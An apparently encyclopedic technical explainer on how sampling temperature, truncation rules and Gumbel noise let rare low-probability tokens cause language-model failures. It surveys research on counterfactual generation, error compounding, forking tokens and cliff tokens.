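# Sampling temperature and low-probability tokens as a source of rare language model failures

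## How a language model chooses the next token

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the text of a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the software usually draws the token at random from a list of candidates with very unequal probabilities. Most draws select a sensible token, but occasionally one selects a token with a tiny probability. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single odd draw can change the rest of the response. The same model can therefore give an acceptable answer to the same prompt thousands of times and a harmful or broken one once.

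Small probabilities matter because the number of draws is large. A service that gives 500-token answers to a million prompts a day makes 500 million draws. An outcome with a one-in-ten-million chance on each draw then occurs about 50 times a day.

### The generation loop

The model starts with a context made up of the user's prompt, any instructions the developer has put before it, and whatever the model has written so far. The network processes this context and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 entries. Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities that can be used to sample a token. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one.

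The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The draw is the only random step. Everything before it is ordinary arithmetic, so in principle the same context always yields the same logits.

### Temperature

Temperature, T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before it applies softmax. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

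`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)`

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the division changes nothing, and the probabilities are the ones the network's own logits imply. A T below 1 stretches the gaps between logits, so the leading token takes a larger share. A T above 1 shrinks the gaps and moves probability towards the unlikely tokens; as T grows without limit, all tokens approach the same probability. The formula has no value at T = 0, since nobody can divide by zero, but as T falls towards zero the leading token's share approaches 100%. Software therefore treats a setting of zero as an instruction to skip the draw and take the token with the largest logit. This is greedy decoding.

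The most probable next token in a given context is the modal token, and every other token is non-modal. Temperature never changes which token is modal, or the ranking of the others. It changes only how far apart they stand. To see by how much, divide the probability of token i by the probability of the modal token m. The denominators cancel, leaving

`p_i / p_m = exp(-(z_m - z_i) / T)`

The margin, z_m - z_i, is the logit gap between the modal token and a competitor. A token with a margin of 7 has odds of exp(-7/T) relative to the modal token, or about 8 in 10 million at T = 0.5, 9 in 10,000 at T = 1 and 5 in 1,000 at T = 1.3. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the odds by roughly 1,100, and raising it from 1 to 1.3 multiplies them by about five.

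Here is the same calculation for a whole (invented) vocabulary of six tokens, after the words "She parked the car in the":

| Next token | Margin | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 0 | 69.6% | 50.1% | 43.8% |
| driveway | 0.5 | 25.6% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| street | 1.5 | 3.5% | 11.2% | 13.8% |
| lot | 2 | 1.3% | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| rain | 3.5 | 0.06% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| soup | 7 | 0.00006% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

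The probability of "soup" at T = 1 is about half the ratio of its probability to that of "garage", because "garage" has only half the total probability. The probability of "driveway" hardly changes between T = 1 and T = 1.3, because it rises relative to "garage" but falls relative to the less likely tokens.

To make the draw, the software lays the six probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At T = 1, "garage" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.501 and "driveway" the stretch from 0.501 to 0.805. A random number of 0.62 therefore gives "driveway", and only a number above 0.9995 gives "soup". These random numbers are the sampling noise. They come from a generator that starts from a seed, so anyone with the seed and the same probabilities can reproduce the draws.

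A one-in-two-thousand chance per draw matters because a response contains many draws. Suppose that each position in a 1,000-token response offered just two candidates, the most likely token and one with a margin of 7. At T = 0.5, about one response in 1,200 would contain at least one of the unlikely tokens. That share would rise to about 60% of responses at T = 1 and about 99% at T = 1.3. Real margins vary enormously between positions, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small chances add up over a long text.

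The size of the vocabulary matters too. Suppose there are 100,000 unlikely tokens, each with a margin of 20. Together they have 0.02% of the probability at T = 1, 2% at T = 1.3, and about 82% at T = 2, far more than the modal token. Each one is still unlikely at T = 2, but there are so many that text sampled at very high temperatures tends to become gibberish.

### Non-modal does not mean wrong

Non-modal tokens are usually not errors. In the parking example, almost half of all draws at T = 1 are non-modal, and nearly all of those continue the sentence well. If a model gives each modal token a probability of 90%, a 500-token response will contain fifty non-modal tokens on average, most of them synonyms, changes of word order or equally good ways to start the next point. Sometimes the non-modal token is the better one. If a model puts 55% on "yes" and 45% on "no" and the correct answer is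 "no", greedy decoding is wrong on every run, while sampling at T = 1 is right 45% of the time.

So sampling a token other than the most likely one creates at most an opportunity for a failure. It matters if it makes the rest of the text go wrong, and the token's probability alone does not show whether it will. The model may well recover in the next sentence from an obvious blunder like "soup". An ordinary word with a 5% probability could do more damage, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply that would otherwise have been a refusal.

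Taking the most probable token at each step, called greedy decoding, does not always produce the most probable response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose a user asks for a holiday destination, and the first token is "The" with probability 60% or "Rome" with probability 40%. After "The", the next token is "Alps" with probability 50%, and the rest is split among "Hague", "Maldives" and others. After "Rome", the model stops 90% of the time. The answer "Rome" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, while "The Alps" has at most 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Greedy decoding still produces "The Alps", because "The" is the more probable first token. Lowering the temperature strengthens this effect, because temperature acts on one token at a time and so makes "The" even more likely to come first.

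The probability of an exact response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 500-token response in which every token had a 90% probability has a probability of about 10^-23. Almost every long response, good or bad, is extremely improbable in its exact wording. A low probability for a particular text is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong with it.

Developers can avoid random sampling by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and many do for tasks with one right answer. Greedy decoding tends to produce dull and repetitive text in longer or more open-ended writing, which is the usual reason for accepting some randomness.

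### Truncation rules

There is a middle course between greedy decoding and drawing from the full vocabulary. A truncation rule bars the low-probability tokens and rescales the rest so that they again sum to one. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. Greedy decoding is the case k = 1.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p.
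- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the modal token's.

Applied to the parking example at T = 1, they give:

| Rule | Tokens kept | Tokens barred |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | garage, driveway, street | lot, rain, soup |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | garage, driveway, street, lot | rain, soup |
| Min-p, fraction 0.02 | garage, driveway, street, lot, rain | soup |

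Under the top-k setting, the probability of "garage" rises from 50.1% to 54.7% when the software rescales the three remaining tokens. The settings in the table are arbitrary, and a different choice would change which rule is strictest. A difference that depends less on the settings appears when one token has nearly all the probability. If "cold" has 98% after "The opposite of hot is" and no other token has more than 1%, top-k with k = 3 still keeps two other tokens, while the top-p and min-p settings above keep only "cold".

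Min-p can also be expressed as a limit on a token's margin. A fraction of 0.02 admits every token whose margin is at most T × ln(50), or 3.9 logits at T = 1. If the software applies temperature before min-p, the limit rises with T. At T = 2 it is 7.8 logits, and "soup" is a candidate again. The temperature experiments discussed later address whether excluding low-probability tokens prevents failures.

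### Defaults, and models without a temperature setting

Most users never change the temperature, so the default determines how much randomness they get. Developers' programs call Anthropic's Claude models through its API, where the temperature can range from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1.0, according to the API reference. Anthropic also warns there that even a temperature of 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic.

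Developers can no longer change the sampling settings on several newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Sending any of these parameters can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026. Anthropic removed all three from the message functions of its Python library in August 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, still accepts them, though Anthropic cautioned in November that text generated with non-default values might not carry its watermark.

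The evidence for OpenAI is more second-hand. The *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial summary whose compiler last checked it against OpenAI's own pages in March 2026, gives a default temperature of 1 and a range from 0 to 2. It lists the setting as unsupported on reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. That fits an error message that a developer posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. The API had refused a temperature of 0.1 and would accept only the default of 1.

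Later models differ in whether they accept a temperature. A user in another forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reported that GPT-5.4 accepts one when the request leaves the reasoning setting at its default, but GPT-5.5 does not. The user attributed this to the models' different defaults for reasoning effort, and added that more of the reasoning models now accept a temperature when the developer turns reasoning off. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to many providers, tells its customers to leave the temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, because OpenAI rejects requests that set it.

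Where the provider fixes the temperature, an outside tester cannot decode greedily to see the modal response or raise the temperature to make unlikely tokens more common. The tester can only send the same prompt repeatedly at the default temperature. If that default is 1 and no truncation rule applies, a token with a margin of 7 still has odds of 9 in 10,000 at every position where it has that margin.

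### What counts as a rare failure

The failure probability of a prompt is the chance that one sampled response to that prompt shows the failure in question, whether that is a harmful instruction, a false statement or a page of nonsense. Papers also call it the elicitation probability or the query risk. Formally, it is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that show the failure:

`q(x) = sum of P(y | x) over all failing responses y`

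Here x is the prompt and P(y | x) is the product of token probabilities described above. We sum over responses because a failure may be fairly common even when every exact wording that contains it is improbable.

The failure probability depends on both the prompt and the sampling settings, since changing the temperature or truncation rule changes every term in the sum. Under strictly greedy decoding there is only one possible response, so the failure probability is either 0 or 1. With sampling it can take any value in between. A rare failure is one whose probability is low but not zero, though there is no agreed threshold for "low". At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester who runs the prompt ten times will see no failures 99.9% of the time, while a million runs in deployment will produce about a hundred.

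## Theory: sampling noise treated as a change of input

A random draw and a reworded prompt can each cause a bad response by changing which token has the highest score, so one inequality covers both. The inequality comes from a different way of making the draw.

### The Gumbel-max form

The draw described earlier uses a single random number on a line from 0 to 1. Software can instead generate a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the token's logit, and take the token with the largest total:

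`token = argmax over i of (z_i / T + g_i)`

Argmax means "the i for which this is largest". The g_i are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right. Each draw can be computed as -ln(-ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Nearly nine in ten draws fall between -1 and 3, and the chance of exceeding a large number x is close to e^-x.

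This procedure gives every token exactly its softmax probability. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, state the result as a theorem with a standard proof, and the proof is short. A Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(-e^-x). Write a_i for z_i / T. Token i wins with a total of x if its own noise equals x - a_i and the noise of every other token j is below x - a_j. Multiplying these probabilities and integrating over all x gives

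`P(i wins) = ∫ exp(a_i - x) × exp(-S × exp(-x)) dx = exp(a_i) / S`

where S is the sum of exp(a_j) over the vocabulary. The right-hand side is the softmax formula.

Here is one (invented) set of noise values for the parking example:

| Next token | Logit relative to "garage" | Noise | Total at T = 1 | Total at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| driveway | -0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
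| street | -1.5 | 0.4 | -1.1 | -2.6 |
| lot | -2 | -0.6 | -2.6 | -4.6 |
| rain | -3.5 | 0.9 | -2.6 | -6.1 |
| soup | -7 | 2.3 | -4.7 | -11.7 |

With the same noise, "driveway" wins at T = 1 and "garage" wins at T = 0.5. "Soup" would win at T = 1 against these competitors only if its noise exceeded 7.6, which happens about once in 2,000 draws.

Once the noise is fixed, the response is a deterministic function of the prompt and the noise. The default sampler in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, implements the formula, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

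### Noise, edits and the margin

Take the modal token m and one competitor i, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The competitor wins if its total is larger, which rearranges to

`g_i - g_m > (z_m - z_i) / T`

So the non-modal token is sampled when its noise exceeds the modal token's noise by more than the margin divided by the temperature. The difference between two Gumbel draws exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + e^x). For a margin of 7 at T = 1, this probability is 1/(1 + e^7), or about 1 in 1,100, which matches the odds given earlier.

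Now take away the noise and edit the prompt instead. Under greedy decoding the competitor wins if the edit raises its logit, relative to the modal token's, by more than 7. Multiplying the inequality by T puts noise and edits in the same units, and their effects add up:

`shift from the edit + T × (g_i - g_m) > margin`

An edit that reduces a margin of 7 logits by 4 does not change the greedy token. But sampling noise then has to overcome only 3 logits, which happens at T = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^3), or 4.7%. The lower-probability token now appears once in 21 draws instead of once in 1,100, so an edit with no visible effect on the greedy response can make a rare failure about fifty times as common.

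This equivalence holds only for one choice at one position. There may be no wording of the prompt that shifts the logits the way a particular draw of noise does. An edit to the prompt also stays in the context and can shift the logits at every later position, whereas the noise is drawn anew at each position.

### A drawn token becomes input

Noise also changes the input more literally, because every sampled token is added to the context. If the sampler draws "soup" after "She parked the car in the", the network computes the same logits for the next token as it would if a person had inserted the word. An unlikely draw is in effect an edit to the input of every later step, and switching to greedy decoding afterwards would not undo it.

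The failure probability can be split up accordingly. Let s be the context so far, p(v | s) the probability that the next token is v, and q(s) the probability that the finished response fails. Then

`q(s) = sum over v of p(v | s) × q(s + v)`

where s + v is the context with v appended. Each token contributes its own probability times the failure probability after it.

Suppose a token with probability 0.002 leads to failure 30% of the time, and the modal token, with the remaining probability of 0.998, leads to failure 0.001% of the time. The unlikely token adds 0.0006 to the overall failure probability, and the modal token adds about 0.00001. The unlikely token therefore accounts for about 98% of all failures, although it appears in only one response in 500.

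Such a failure is sensitive to temperature. If temperature affected only this one draw, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the unlikely token's probability from 0.002 to 0.000004, and the total failure probability from about 6 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Most of the remaining failures would come after the modal token. If instead failure followed the modal token 1% of the time, the unlikely token would account for only 6% of failures, and suppressing it would prevent few of them. Experiments that force a single token and then sample the rest can show which case applies, because they measure q(s + v) directly. The next section covers them.

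The formula also implies that q(s) is the average of its possible values after the next token. A single token can raise the failure probability from 0.0006 to 0.3, but the other tokens must then lower it slightly on average.

### Holding the noise fixed

Writing the response as a function of prompt and noise lets an investigator change one and keep the other fixed. Suppose a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea, and an investigator wants to know how it would have continued if the colour had been purple. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the word and reuses the original noise at every later position. With new noise, the continuation may differ even if the changed word has no effect. In the paper's illustration, the sentence keeps its form and purple becomes the colour of lavender.

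To reproduce the same noise when a run restarts in the middle of a response, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise from it. Reusing the random seed alone would not work, because the restarted run needs fewer random numbers and each one would land at the wrong position. Storing the state also takes far less memory than storing a Gumbel value for every token in the vocabulary. They implemented the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct.

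An operator who had saved the noise from a failed response could reuse it to test whether an extra instruction would have prevented that failure. The result would apply only to that incident, because the same instruction may cause a failure under different noise. Estimating how often the instruction prevents failures and how often it causes them still requires many runs.

The answer also depends on how the software draws tokens. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, two procedures can have identical probabilities for every prompt and still give different results for what would have happened in a particular run. The Gumbel-max procedure has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the original token stays unless another token's probability has risen relative to it. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, token A has probability 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the sampler draws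 A. If a change to the input raises A to 0.7, the same noise must give A again.

Choosing a token by where a single random number falls on a line lacks this property. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and are laid out along the line in that order. The number 0.65 selects the middle token, whose stretch runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.52 and 0.38, the middle token's probability grows by the largest factor, but its stretch now ends at 0.62, so the same number selects the third token.

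Stability is a reasonable requirement, but the model's probabilities don't single out the procedure that has it. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel procedure partly because it matches a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Chatzi and colleagues add that top-k and top-p can break the stability guarantee, because a token that the rule excluded in the original run may become a candidate after the edit and win because of noise that had no effect before.

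Often nobody has recorded the noise used to generate a text, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values that would have produced it, then rerun the generation with those values on a modified model. In GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, they found that modifications aimed at one behaviour had side effects. For example, changes intended to affect gender altered unrelated completions.

Keeping the sampling noise fixed preserves tokens, but the same token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront the animal. A token-level method makes "2" more likely in the second scene because it appeared in the first, so it predicts a brave action even though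 the model had acted cautiously. Pona and colleagues instead classify the action, for example as cautious or courageous, and carry that class over to the new scene. Their method kept meaning more consistent than the token-level method did on a set of text games and two writing tasks. The same problem applies to harmful responses, where the word "Sure" may begin compliance in one context and a polite refusal in another.

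### Comparing models with shared noise

Shared noise is more practically useful for comparing two models. Suppose someone tests two copies of the same model without knowing that they are identical. With separate noise, one copy will answer some questions correctly that the other gets wrong, and the tester needs many runs to show that the difference is due to chance. If the copies share the same noise, they give identical answers every time.

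Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this coupled generation and derive how much it helps. The variance of the difference between two models' scores, which determines how many runs a tester needs, satisfies

`Var(separate noise) = Var(shared noise) + 2 × Cov`

where Cov is the covariance of the two scores under shared noise. If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same noise, the covariance is positive and sharing reduces the variance. Consider two versions of a model that each fail once in 1,000 runs and share 80% of the noise values that cause failure. The variance of the difference is about 0.002 with separate noise and 0.0004 with shared noise, so the tester needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

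Real models may not share their failures to that extent. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise reduces the variance in two settings with single-token answers, one of which also requires the models to be sufficiently similar. Their evidence for longer answers is experimental. On benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, evaluations with shared noise reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. The basic method also requires the models to have the same vocabulary. In a long response, two models may choose different tokens early on, after which the same noise acts on different contexts. The benefit could then fade, though this should be less of a problem for fine-tuned versions of one model than for unrelated models.

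Sharing noise leaves each model's probabilities unchanged, so it does not make a rare failure easier to find in a single model. It can change the results of side-by-side comparisons, because a judge's verdict depends on which two responses appear together. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with more than two models even the ranking can change, and that collecting more samples does not remove the discrepancy.

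### Measuring sensitivity to the prompt

Outside testers usually cannot control the sampling noise. If they change one word of a prompt and the response changes, the edit may not be the cause, since a second run of the original prompt would probably have produced a different response too. To measure the edit's effect, they have to compare the distribution of responses to the original prompt with the distribution of responses to the edited one.

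Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, turn this into a test that needs only sampled responses. For each token in the prompt, they substitute a token with a similar meaning and sample a set of responses to both versions. They convert each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two wordings of the same medical recommendation count as similar. Then they compare the similarities between the two sets with the similarities within the original set, which show how much responses vary by chance. A statistic called the energy distance summarises the difference, and a p-value gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the substitution had no effect. In one example, the response to a request for legal advice depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

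A test of this kind detects changes in typical responses, but changes in rare failures are much harder to detect. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and changes nothing else. With 50 responses to each version, about 60% of tests would contain no failures, and the average similarity would barely change. A tester who cares about a specific failure has to estimate its probability under each prompt. The work on forecasting failures across many prompts, discussed later, measures how much rewording changes that probability.

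### Where the analogy fails

Researchers who study attacks usually ask whether any permitted change to the input can break a system. The corresponding question for sampling would be whether any draw of the sampling noise can lead to a failure. Without a truncation rule, the answer is always yes. Softmax gives every token a positive probability when the logits are finite, so however the model is trained, every string up to the length limit also has a positive probability, including those that count as failures.

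In practice, a computer cannot produce every string, because a 64-bit seed allows only about 2 × 10^19 streams of noise and there are 10^2,500 possible strings of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Nobody knows in advance which strings the seeds leave out, so this limit can't be used to rule out a particular failure. A truncation rule does give some strings a probability of exactly zero, but it still allows every failure made up of reasonably likely tokens.

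Robustness against all noise is unattainable, so the useful quantity is the probability that noise causes a failure. Sampling is easier to analyse than an attack because its noise has a known distribution and nobody selects it to do harm. An attacker who can shift a logit by 7 will do so every time, while noise at T = 1 overcomes a margin of 7 about once in 1,100 tries. There is no comparable formula for how often a user's edit will happen to shift a logit by 7.

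The distinction weakens when a person can request as many responses as they like and deliberately keep the one they want, even though the noise is still random. Someone who sends a prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a 1-in-1,000 response at least once.

### Do errors compound over a long response?

A better-known theoretical argument concerns the number of draws. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University who was then also at Meta, put it on a slide in his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

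`P(correct) = (1 - e)^n`

and the probability that it has gone wrong is 1 - (1 - e)^n. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. LeCun concluded that language models which write one token at a time are doomed, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He used the formula again at a seminar in September 2025, this time with the assumption printed beside it (reported by the trade site PPC Land in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists two further assumptions, that the error rate is the same at every position and that the model never recovers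 from an error.

Independence may be the least important of these. Let e_t be the probability that token t leaves the set of correct answers, given that no earlier token has. Then P(correct) equals (1 - e_1) × (1 - e_2) × ... × (1 - e_n) by the chain rule, however the errors depend on each other. P(correct) decays exponentially if e_t stays above some fixed positive value as the text grows. If e_t is 1% for the first 20 tokens and 0.001% for the next 980, the whole response is correct 81% of the time. If e_t were 1% for all 1,000 tokens, it would be correct about 1 time in 23,000.

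Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real text resembles the uneven case. They divide the n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby words largely determine:

`P(correct) ≈ (1 - e_key)^k × (1 - e_non)^(n - k)`

If e_non approaches zero, reliability depends on how k grows with length n. If k stops growing, the risk stops growing too. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the probability of a correct answer falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay.

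Their evidence supports the division better than it supports the slow decay. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is the same for texts of every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They only hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. A token can also depend on distant context without being able to ruin the answer.

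The other disputed assumption is that errors are irreversible. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends it on the grounds that the model itself cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through later reasoning. Ordinary sampling never deletes a token, but later text can correct earlier text, and Arbuzov and colleagues point out that models routinely revise their own working as they write.

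Miranda suggests a simple alternative in which the text moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose it goes off track with probability 1% at each step and returns with probability 10%. As the text gets longer, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits systems that include an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, but reports no results yet.

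Whether recovery helps depends on the failure. A model that makes an arithmetic slip can correct it two lines later and still give the right answer. But if it runs a command that deletes the wrong files, or reveals a password halfway through a response, apologizing in the next sentence does not undo the harm. For failures like these, what matters is the chance that the model ever goes off track, and LeCun's formula has the right form if the error rate is allowed to vary by position.

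Nor does dependence between errors always make things better. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which errors left in the context raise the chance of further errors. If every step starts with the same failure probability q, and earlier errors add to it with strength c, the failure probability at step t is roughly

`q_t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t - 1)`

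With q = 0.1% and c = 0.01, the failure probability at step 100 is about 0.27%, nearly three times the starting value. These numbers are only illustrative because the formula is a qualitative approximation that was not fitted to data in its source.

Some quantities do decay exponentially without any harm. According to a calculation in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, if a model's distribution differs at all from that of the text it imitates, typical model text becomes exponentially less probable than typical original text under the original distribution as the text gets longer. A lasting preference for "large" over "big" would be enough to cause this. Such divergence does not indicate whether the model's answers are correct.

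### Errors in execution and errors in learning

The compounding argument assumes that the model has learned good next-token probabilities but makes errors when generating text from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish this case from one in which the model learned the wrong probabilities. If the model gives the right token a high probability at each step, a program around it can detect an error, go back and try again. But there is no good plan for such a program to recover if the model never learned which token is right.

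They trace the learning problem to teacher-forcing, the usual training method, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer from the correct tokens before it. Their test case is a puzzle with several paths leading out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. The puzzle is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal.

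During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to the current point. From the second step on, it can find the next point by looking up the only connection that leads onwards, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut correctly predicts almost every token, so the model has little pressure to learn the backwards method and doesn't learn the one difficult choice, the first step away from the centre. Transformer and Mamba models both failed on new puzzles of the type they had trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the correct path, solved the problem in some settings.

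At run time the two kinds of error can look alike. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a model that has not learned the early token will probably get it wrong and then have to continue from its own mistake, which can cause a cascade of errors. Each later step may be a good continuation of the mistaken text.

The effect of temperature on errors depends on the model's logits. When the right token has the highest logit by a margin of 7, sampling rarely picks a wrong token, and lowering the temperature makes this rarer. If the model hasn't learned which of five paths is right and gives them equal logits, sampling picks a wrong one 80% of the time at any temperature above zero. If one wrong path has a slightly higher logit than the others, lowering the temperature makes errors more frequent, and greedy decoding always picks that wrong path.

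## Experiments that change a single token

An experimenter can measure how much harm a token does by inserting it into a response, sampling many continuations and counting how many fail. The fraction that fail estimates the failure probability after that token, which is one of the two factors in the previous section's decomposition. Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer and count wrong answers as failures.

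### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for forking tokens, which change the outcome of the rest of the text when replaced by a plausible alternative. Suppose a user asks who the British head of state is, and the model begins by writing the current year. After "2021" it will probably answer Queen Elizabeth, and after "2024" King Charles.

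Their method has four steps:

1. Generate one response, the base path, by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, take every token with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten tokens), append it to the base path up to that point, and sample 30 continuations.
3. Use a second language model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
4. Combine the answers into one distribution per position, weighting each token's continuations by that token's probability.

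If the distribution of final answers stays level along the response, the token choices in that stretch don't affect the outcome. A sudden jump in the distribution marks a fork. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate real jumps from random fluctuations, and counted a response as forked if the statistical model gave at least 90% confidence in one or more jumps. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Analyzing each response required sampling about a million tokens.

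| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a fork |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
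| CoinFlip | Work out whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |

With so few questions, an observed rate of 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Unsurprisingly, many of the forks in LastLetter also occur where the model writes its answer.

Other forks occurred at tokens that look harmless, including spaces and punctuation. In one maths problem, an opening bracket after the words "weekly consumption" made $3,528 the most likely final answer, while a different token in the same place made it $504. Both answers were wrong; the correct answer was 21.

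Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it was a fork. Less probable tokens were, if anything, slightly less likely to be forks. But the base paths were greedy, so every token they checked was the most likely one at its position, and we can infer little about rare draws from this result.

They also estimated the chance that a response reaches its end without sampling any token that would greatly change the distribution of answers. The averages ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA. These figures deserve less weight than the table because the CoinFlip average of 20% is hard to reconcile with the final answer nearly always being settled from the first token in that task.

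Estimates from 30 continuations are also imprecise. If half of all continuations would end in a given answer, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so neighbouring positions can differ noticeably by chance. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per alternative, on 100 exam questions and two open models with 8 billion parameters, and used up to 1,000 continuations for two questions. As the number of continuations grew, most of the small jumps disappeared and a few sharp ones remained. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected if chance is their only cause.

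Real forks exist, but they are sparser than they appeared in the original curves. The follow-up covers only multiple-choice questions and fairly short responses. It also shows that smoothing the curve between forks makes 30 continuations about as informative as 100, although smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data at the largest forks.

### Tokens that the model actually draws

Forcing a token into a response does not show how often the model would draw it. Even when the experimenter can read the token's probability, tokens below the 5% cut-off remain untested. In the parking example, that cut-off at T = 1 would keep "garage", "driveway", "street" and "lot" and drop "rain" and "soup".

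Testing every possible token is not a realistic alternative. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 30 continuations for each token at each position, examining one 200-token response would take 600 million continuations. Even then, if none of a token's 30 continuations failed, the failure rate after that token could still be nearly 10%.

Starting from the greedy response is also a problem, because sampled responses soon diverge from it. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, only about one sampled response in 200 still matches the greedy response after 50 tokens. When an experiment changes the token at position 100, users may therefore almost never reach the exact text that precedes it.

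Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, avoided both problems by starting from ordinary sampled responses. They took seven open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, none larger than 8 billion parameters, and sampled one response from each model to each of 230 maths problems. They then restarted each response after every token, ran 64 continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer. A cliff token is one at which this success probability drops by more than

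`0.1 + 1.645 × SE`

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. In one example, a Llama model had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote 7 where the 3 belonged, and most continuations after that token gave a wrong answer.

Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 responses. Some may be false alarms, because where the success probability is steady at 50%, chance alone produces a drop big enough to count as a cliff at about one position in 300.

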